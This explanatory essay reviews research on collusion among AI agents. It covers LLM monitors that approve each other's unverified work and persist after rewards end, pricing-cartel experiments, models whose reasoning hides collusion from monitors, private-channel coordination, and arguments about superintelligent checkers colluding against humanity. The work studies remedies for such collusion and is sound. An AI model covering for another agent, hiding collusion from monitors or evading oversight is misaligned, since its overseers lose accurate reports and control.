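The experiment used GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Cahyono paired each model with itself and had the two agents play with the reward in place until both had accepted in two episodes, then saved the whole history. This produced 15 histories per model, 45 in all. Cahyono resumed each history many times with a single change, usually for five more episodes. Including the comparison groups, there were 1,325 runs. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

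| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty of 10 points, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
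| Both agents replaced, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never had the reward never colluded, so the reward was necessary to start the collusion. Ending the reward had much less effect. The agents had read the notice that rewards had ended, and one Gemini agent wrote "Now, with no rewards, I'm torn" before accepting the other agent's work. Nine of the DeepSeek and Gemini pairs had explicitly agreed in their messages to accept each other's work, and they colluded in all 43 of their episodes after the notice.

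One explanation is that the agents were just repeating their earlier verdicts. To test this, Cahyono cut off the histories before the first mutual acceptance, which left mostly rejections, and changed the rule to allow verdicts based on a summary. In 88 of 90 cases, the agents' first verdict under the new rule was to accept, so their earlier rejections did not keep them rejecting.

Of these changes, only the penalty creates the temptation to defect that cartel members face, and it had no significant effect when it wasn't explained. The agents may have been sustaining each other's acceptance, as sellers might, or each may have been following its own habit and barely reacting to a lower score. Combining the penalty with a new partner would have helped to distinguish these possibilities, but Cahyono didn't do this. Explaining the penalty had a large effect on GPT-6-Luna but much smaller effects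 on the other two.

Cahyono also tested replacing one agent when the reward stopped. The replacement had no memory and never accepted, so the new pair never colluded. But the original agent still accepted in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. An agent that accepted only in return for acceptance would have stopped. The GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents accepted less often than they had with their old partners (88% and 100%, respectively). They may have been retaliating mildly, or the newcomer's insistence on the complete log may have reminded them of the rule. When Cahyono told the GPT-6-Luna agents that they had a new partner, their rate stayed at 73%.

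While the reward continued, collusion often re-formed when an experienced agent was paired with a newcomer. With GPT-6-Luna, these pairs accepted each other's work twice more within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. With Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs did so in every run, with or without an experienced agent. When the newcomer was a different model from the experienced agent, collusion re-formed in 69 of 90 runs, while it formed in 38 of 90 runs with two new agents of the same two models.

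When an experienced colluder and a newcomer collude, that doesn't show that the experienced agent recruited the newcomer. A pair counts as colluding only when both agents accept, and the experienced one already did, so the newcomer only had to learn from its own reward, as any new agent does. GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek newcomers accepted no more reliably beside an experienced agent than beside another new one. Gemini newcomers accepted in 49% of verdicts beside an experienced agent, compared with 22% beside another new one, so influence from the partner is plausible only for Gemini.

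### Where the behaviour is stored

Wiping both agents' memories ended collusion in every history, but removing part of the memory usually didn't. After stopping the reward, Cahyono separately deleted the past messages, the private reflections and the reasons the agents had given for their verdicts. DeepSeek's collusion barely changed in any of these cases. Gemini's fell to 45% without the messages. GPT-6-Luna's fell to 26% without the reasons for the verdicts and to zero without the messages.

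A small test with five GPT-6-Luna histories limited agents' memory to their most recent episodes. With a memory of two episodes, collusion ended as soon as the reward did. With a memory of five, it continued in 24% of the next five episodes, then stopped as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. Agents with a full memory still colluded 72% of the time up to ten episodes after the reward ended. GPT-6-Luna seems to have relied on remembering that accepting had once been rewarded, since the later, unrewarded acceptances didn't sustain the collusion.

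The most effective change was to repair the channel. Agents that had colluded judged the evidence properly once they could get it. Cahyono told them that the channel could now carry complete logs, then planted faults in one agent's work for three episodes. The other agent accepted the faulty work in none of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, none of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents with no memory of colluding accepted none.

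Further tests with GPT-6-Luna suggest that the agents did not act out of obligation to one another. In one test, an auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log, and said that the partner would lose 10 points for an honest "no". The colluding agents had accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work without the log in those episodes, but none of them lied to the auditor. In another test, the partner admitted that its work might be wrong and added, "I accepted your last one; please accept mine." The colluding agents accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 such cases.

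These results come mostly from one type of task, and from pairs that had started colluding within ten rewarded episodes. Pairs that took longer to start might also stop more easily. Cahyono repeated most of the experiment with five GPT-6-Luna pairs that searched databases instead of checking code. Collusion again continued when the reward stopped without notice, in 12 of 25 episodes, but occurred in only 1 of 25 when the agents were told.

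### How different is this from the Q-learners?

Cahyono contrasts these language models with Q-learners, which mostly stop colluding when they meet a new rival. Eschenbaum and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, attribute this to policies that fit one training partner too closely. The language models had learned a more general rule, that a summary is good enough evidence, and could apply it to any partner.

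The comparison is less direct than it looks, though, because the Q-learner tests, including the one by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, paired two algorithms that had each already learned to collude with a different partner, while Cahyono always brought in an agent with no experience. Cahyono's experiment didn't pair two colluders that had learned with different partners. They would probably have kept accepting, since most colluders did so even beside a partner that rejected everything.

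The two games also have different incentives. A seller profits from a high price only if its rival's price is also high, whereas a monitor benefits from accepting work that is probably correct whatever its partner does. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the incentives rather than the type of AI.

Cahyono did try the same method with GPT-6-Luna in Calvano's market. Three of five pairs reached stable collusive prices. After one seller was replaced, both prices were in the collusive range in only 9 of 30 periods, compared with all 30 when both sellers stayed. But the new sellers started with prices above the monopoly level and didn't restore competition, so the test couldn't show whether collusion would have survived a competitive newcomer.

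Mutual checking also differs from one-way monitoring. Cahyono's agents judge each other, and each correct verdict rewards both the judge and the agent being judged. An ordinary monitor isn't judged by the agent it oversees, may have a separate reward, and usually has a rule it can follow. The rates in the experiment therefore aren't estimates of how often a monitor would cover for an agent.

An ordinary monitor could plausibly keep a habit after it stops being rewarded, without cooperating with the agent. Suppose a company's monitor keeps notes on its past reviews, and for a few weeks it earned good ratings by approving work based on the agent's own summaries. If the company then changes how it rates the monitor but leaves the notes, the monitor may keep approving work based on summaries, even for a different agent. The company could test for this by giving the same work to two copies of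 the monitor, one with the notes and one without.

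## Do remedies against cartels also work in oversight?

Competition authorities have spent decades working out how to prevent cartels, punish them and get their members to confess. Idowu and colleagues argue that AI developers should build on this experience, and they suggest an AI version of each main remedy. Some of these would be easier to apply to AI than to cartels. A company can replace its monitor within minutes, record everything the monitor does and set its rewards to any value. But a remedy works against a cartel by acting on something the cartel needs, such as the profit from high prices or a clear view of the other members' prices. We can expect it to work on a monitor and an agent only if they need the same thing.

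### Penalties

Fines are meant to make colluding less profitable than competing. In 2016, for example, the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for a long-running price cartel. With learning algorithms, a designer can subtract the fine from the reward. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which Q-learning sellers paid a penalty whenever they charged more than the market average. Collusion fell steeply as the penalty grew, and a large enough penalty almost eliminated it.

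Small fines, however, did not clearly reduce collusion when *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* tested them in Calvano's market, using a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Two copies of the model set prices and another copy, the "warden", decided how much to fine them. The average profit gain was 0.44 without the warden and 0.39 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The fines were generally a few per cent of profits. Without a warden, each seller earned about 27.4 a round for every 100 customers, compared with 22.3 under competition, so a fine would have had to take nearly a fifth of its profit to make colluding no more profitable than competing.

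A company can easily make a monitor's penalties large enough, but it is harder to know when to impose them. Chica's penalty depended on prices, which everyone in the market could see. A penalty for letting a flaw through depends on somebody else finding the flaw, and the company uses a monitor because it can't find all the flaws itself. The penalty also has to change the monitor's behaviour, and two of the three models Cahyono tested mostly kept colluding despite a penalty.

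Idowu and colleagues worry that a developer could escape sanctions by releasing a slightly altered model under a new name. That would be a serious problem for a marketplace whose agents belong to outside parties. It matters much less to a company that runs both the monitor and the agent, since the company decides when either one changes.

### Immunity for the first to confess

In many countries, only the first cartel member to confess escapes punishment. The truck maker MAN revealed the cartel it belonged to and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Competition lawyers call this leniency, but we call it immunity here to avoid confusion with a lenient monitor. Immunity works because each member has evidence against the others and reason to fear that one of them will confess first.

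A pricing algorithm can't confess to a regulator, so Banerjee (2023), as described by Idowu and colleagues, proposes rewarding it for cutting its price instead. The first seller to abandon the high price gets a revenue guarantee, which pays out only if its rivals then cut their own prices to punish it. Every seller should therefore have an incentive to cut its price first. Prices would fall to the competitive level at once, and the regulator would never have to pay.

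For a monitor, the equivalent of confessing is doing its job and reporting the agent. A bounty could make this more attractive. In the made-up arrangement from the auditing game, where the monitor audited one task in ten, a monitor that broke the arrangement would gain 4 at once and lose 0.4 in every later round. If each round has a 0.95 chance of leading to another, the later losses add up to 0.4 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 7.6, so the monitor does better by staying silent unless it is offered a one-off bounty of more than 3.6. If the chance is 0.99, the later losses add up to 39.6 and the bounty has to be more than 35.6. Idowu and colleagues also argue, without numbers, that a single payment will tempt colluders less the longer they expect to deal with each other.

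The company would have to pay only for proof, to avoid encouraging false accusations. Even then, the pair could take turns misbehaving and reporting to collect bounties, a risk Banerjee identified for sellers.

Idowu and colleagues cite no test of such a scheme on a monitor and an agent. It may be unnecessary for some models, since Cahyono's GPT-6-Luna agents told an auditor the truth about their partners as soon as it asked. A bounty would also be useless when a monitor overlooks a flaw because it would have made the same mistake, since that monitor has no collusion to confess.

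### Rotation

Government agencies rotate their staff partly because officials who deal with one industry for years can come to share its views. Idowu and colleagues suggest doing the same with AI by regularly changing the model versions, the models' partners or how the oversight is set up.

Human inspectors who move to a new post leave their relationships behind but keep their habits. With an AI monitor, the company can choose which of these to change. Wiping the monitor's memory should end any arrangement that depends on past dealings, while switching to a different model changes its habits and blind spots. Starting a new copy of the same model and giving it the old notes changes very little.

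Giving Q-learners new partners ended most of their collusion, at least for a while. But in Cahyono's experiment, newcomers often took up the same behaviour while it was still rewarded. Changing partners can therefore remove a shared history, but the company also has to stop rewarding collusion. In Gujarat, limiting how long auditors could keep a client wasn't enough either.

### Warnings, vetoes and reading the reasoning

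Collusion is easier when nobody outside the market is paying attention. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* tested whether merely telling sellers that someone was watching would reduce collusion. The table shows averages over 20 runs of 300 rounds, in a market where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92.

| Instructions to both sellers | Average price | Profit gain |
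|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| The same, and your behaviour will be monitored | 1.62 | 0.28 |
| The same, and your thoughts will be monitored | 1.72 | 0.44 |
| The same, and both will be monitored | 1.57 | 0.28 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 |

Warnings about behaviour seem to have helped a little, though the runs varied so much that the fall in profit gain could be due to chance. There is more convincing evidence that prices fell when the warning covered both behaviour and thoughts. The instruction to avoid collusion left customers worse off. Sellers charged nearly the monopoly price on average, and their profits fell only because they set prices so badly. Anyone who looked only at profits would have concluded that the instruction had worked. A more capable model, GPT-5.4, followed such instructions better.

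*Oversight is Not Compliance*, a study by Anto and Vazquez from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, went beyond warnings in a simulated market with two sellers. A regulator either just logged what happened, asked for one revision, or used a veto. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level. Revision worked best on DeepSeek-Chat V3, whose prices fell below that level, while GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices too high whatever the regulator did. The estimated effect on the study's index of supracompetitive pricing was −0.89 for the veto and −0.46 for revision, but these estimates are of little use to a regulator who doesn't know which model a firm is using.

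The models' notes suggest that they understood the rule differently. DeepSeek treated the regulator's cap as a target to beat, and GPT-5.4 mini settled just below it. Claude wrote about the lower price as if it had found that price in the market. A company has an advantage over a regulator because it knows which model it uses as a monitor and can test different interventions on that model before relying on any of them.

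The regulator might also read the reasoning that models write before they choose a price. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, examined whether this would reveal collusion by nine models. They used another model to list the causal claims in each seller's reasoning, for example that the rival's price affected its own. They then ran statistical tests of which recorded prices, sales and profits helped to predict which others, and scored how well the claims matched the results.

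GPT-5's reasoning matched its behaviour best, scoring 0.94 out of 1, but its profit gain was still 0.56. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of the lowest scores for this match, 0.68, and came close to a perfect cartel, with a profit gain of 0.98. Yet Sonnet wrote openly about cooperating and priced accordingly, so a regulator could have spotted its collusion by reading its reasoning, even though the study's subtitle says that such monitoring "cannot detect" collusion. The results do rule out relying on the same sign of collusion for every model. Across the nine models, there was no clear relationship between how much a model colluded and how well its reasoning matched its behaviour, though nine models are too few to detect a weak one.

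*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports an even larger gap between words and actions. The researchers looked for rounds after which expected profits rose or fell sharply, and used the model's internal activity in those rounds to find a direction associated with collusion. Pushing the activity one way or the other along this direction moved the model's profit gain between 0.01 and 0.78. A judge model that read the reasoning estimated the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout, and none of the seven judge models they tried could track the change. Pushing on a model's internal activity may itself create a gap between its words and its actions. When the prompt openly told the sellers to collude, their reasoning did show it.

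The same intervention was the most effective remedy in the study, bringing prices almost down to the competitive level. No antitrust authority could do anything like this to a firm's managers, but a company could in principle do it to a monitor if it had a reliable measure of how lenient the monitor was at each moment. The researchers had such a measure for prices because they could calculate profits from the demand formula.

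Another approach is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise collusion from a model's internal activity. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) finds that probes do very well on existing tests, but mostly because the tests are flawed. For instance, the monitor could see the outcome, and probes mainly detected the instruction to collude. Probes also beat text-reading monitors partly because those monitors saw only a public record in which the collusion rarely appeared. With these flaws corrected, probes could still detect a collusive goal, including one that training had built into the model, and one probe detected the decision itself, but all of them raised too many false alarms. The paper leaves to future work collusion that arises without any instruction, which is the kind the pricing experiments found.

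### When the suspect is the watcher

A regulator is outside the cartel, doesn't profit from high prices, and can get information from customers, documents and former members. In oversight, however, the monitor is the company's main source of information about the agent, so a company that suspects the monitor of covering for the agent can't find out by reading the monitor's reports.

Idowu and colleagues recommend keeping oversight separate from operation, so that the team that trains an agent doesn't also decide what counts as collusion. This would stop a team from choosing the most lenient monitor for its own agent, but it wouldn't make a lenient monitor stricter. The company could have another AI system watch the monitor, but then it would need to know whether it could trust that system. At some point it needs a check that doesn't depend on the judgement of any system under suspicion, such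 as running a test on the code, having people inspect a sample, or planting flaws to see whether the monitor reports them.

Suppose an agent submits 1,000 changes a week, of which 50 are flawed, and the monitor catches 30 of these and raises no false alarms. If the company rechecks a random fifth of the 970 approved changes, it will find about 4 of the 20 missed flaws. With a better monitor, which catches 45, it would find about 1. If it found 2 in a week, it could hardly tell which kind of monitor it had. If it planted 50 flaws, the difference would be clearer, because the better monitor would miss about 5 and the worse one about 20. However, the monitor may do better on planted flaws than on real ones, so the company still needs to recheck some ordinary work.

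*Colosseum* tests for collusion among agents that work together on tasks such as assigning software jobs, transferring hospital patients and scheduling meetings. Because the researchers know the best possible joint result, they can calculate how much better each agent could have done by acting differently. They gave two of the agents a private channel and compared how well the pair did, relative to the other agents, with how well it did when everyone shared one public channel. GPT-5.4 separately read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

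Nobody told the pair to collude, but with 11 of the 19 models tested, it gained an advantage over the others. Only two models' messages scored at least one point higher for collusion. The researchers take this as a sign that most models collude when they have a private channel, often without showing it in their messages. But they counted any advantage above zero. If the channel made no difference, about half of the models would still show an advantage by chance, and 11 or more would do so about a third of the time. In one example of the private messages, an agent tells another which job it will take so that they don't both choose the same one, which is quite innocent. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra way to communicate.

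The evidence was much stronger when the instructions told the pair to maximise their joint reward. Then 15 of the 19 models gained an advantage, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, and 15 scored at least a point higher on the messages. Even then, models whose messages looked more collusive did not reliably gain a larger advantage. Some agents planned to collude and then chose actions that didn't help them.

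Two remedies significantly reduced collusion in *Colosseum*: auditing the private channel and verifying the agents' claims, such as who was available for a meeting. Verification is more useful for oversight because it doesn't require anyone to recognise collusion. A company could require its monitor to submit evidence with every approval, and could rerun some of the tests itself. The experiments don't show how well this would work on a monitor, because the agents were peers on a shared task, mostly copies of one model, and the researchers knew in advance which of them might be colluding.

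### More monitors, or different ones

Adding sellers makes a cartel harder to sustain, because each member gets a smaller share of the collusive profit and has more to gain by undercutting. When Lee and Park went from two sellers to three, profit gain fell from 0.98 to 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 0.56 to 0.27 for GPT-5 and from 0.37 to 0.19 for Claude Haiku 4.5. These scores are comparable because they recalculated the competitive and monopoly profits for three sellers. Prices stayed above the competitive level even with three sellers. The size of the drop in profit gain is uncertain, because each model had only six runs and the results differed widely between runs. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that some kinds of variety among sellers can also make collusion harder.

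Extra monitors help because the agent has to get past all of them and one may notice what another has missed, not because they have to share a fixed profit. How much they help depends on how the company combines their reports. Suppose three monitors each miss 20% of flaws, and their errors are unrelated. If a single report is enough to block the code, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of flaws get through. If the company goes by majority vote, 10.4% get through, and an agent needs only two of the monitors to collude with it. But blocking code after a single report also means more false alarms. If each monitor wrongly reports 5% of sound code, the three together will block about 14% of it.

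If the monitors are all copies of one model, their misses are probably related. Suppose half of the flaws that each monitor misses are flaws that none of the three can detect. Then about 10% of flaws get through even if a single report is enough to stop one, and adding more copies won't reduce this. Different models may miss different flaws, so variety could be more valuable among monitors than among sellers. It may also be harder to achieve, since the more capable models in Goel and colleagues' study made more similar mistakes.

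### Would very capable systems cooperate anyway?

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, made the number and variety of AI systems part of a much more ambitious argument. He claims that people could safely use AI systems far more capable than themselves without trusting any one of them, provided that the systems check each other under the right conditions. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later adaptation of the argument, says collusion is easier when the participants are few, have similar histories and aims, and can communicate freely. It is also easier when they make repeated decisions that the others can see, when they all know that these conditions hold, and when collusion can succeed without everyone taking part.

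Designers can reverse all of these conditions, and Drexler argues that they would often want to do so anyway. Having several different systems propose answers and several others look for faults improves the answers, and any one of the critics could expose a deception. Designers can also give each system only the information it needs, and a model that doesn't change from one problem to the next has no history with the others. Competition authorities already do similar things. Idowu and colleagues mention sealed bids, which let a cartel member undercut the others without their noticing at once, and a case in which the European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing their intended prices.

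Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, expects the opposite. He argues that 20 superintelligent systems with different aims would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. In his example, one system designs nanotechnology and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while a second system checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. Neither gets anything if the checker rejects the design, so the designer could commit itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves it. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a strong reason to approve.

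This would be an enormous side payment, larger than any reward a company could offer the checker. Giving the systems different aims doesn't help much, because two systems can gain from a deal unless their aims are exactly opposed. Kenton and colleagues trained their generator and critic with exactly opposed rewards, but opposed rewards in training don't guarantee that the resulting models will have opposed aims.

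Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether one system can verify another's commitments. People usually can't verify each other's, so cartels depend on repeated dealings, visible prices and the threat of a price war. Drexler's conditions remove these supports. But if a checker could work out from the designer's code that the designer was bound to keep its promise, the two wouldn't need these supports, and a deal could succeed the first time they met. Yudkowsky says this ability "excludes human-level intelligences", so his example doesn't contradict Drexler about less capable systems. Drexler might answer that a checker doesn't need access to the designer's code and that developers can withhold it. But Yudkowsky thinks sufficiently capable systems could coordinate by reasoning about what each other's code probably contains.

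Current models can coordinate well without negotiating. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) placed agents on a simulated grid, where each had to choose a goal to travel to. The agents first exchanged lists of the goals they preferred. When several wanted the same goal, each separately named the agent that should have it. For five of the seven models tested, the agents agreed at the first attempt in more than 90% of cases, and the best model reached 99.0%. Preventing discussion between agents is therefore not enough to stop them from coordinating. However, these agents were all copies of one model and had the same information. They also all wanted to agree, so they had no need for commitments that the others could verify.

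Different models may find it harder to coordinate. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of two agents that must choose the same number from 1 to 100 without communicating. They can succeed only if the same number stands out to both. The paper raises the possibility that different models find different options obvious, and so could fail to coordinate even though each is capable on its own. This would support Drexler's emphasis on variety, though models trained on much the same text may not differ enough.

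Having many agents does little by itself to prevent collusion. Wijk and colleagues found that the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face coordinated even though they ran in separate sandboxes. Restrictions on communication help only if agents can't get around them, so a company that relies on such restrictions has to keep checking for unintended channels.

None of this evidence tests the ability that Yudkowsky's argument depends on. A more direct experiment would let two different models read each other's code and instructions before playing a single round of a prisoner's dilemma. In some trials, the code would guarantee that the other player cooperates if its partner does, and in others it would only appear to. If models cooperated in both cases, they would be easy to fool, and deals between them would be unreliable. If they cooperated only when the guarantee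 was real, they would have at least a simple form of the ability Yudkowsky describes. Separating them or preventing repeated contact would then no longer be a reliable safeguard.
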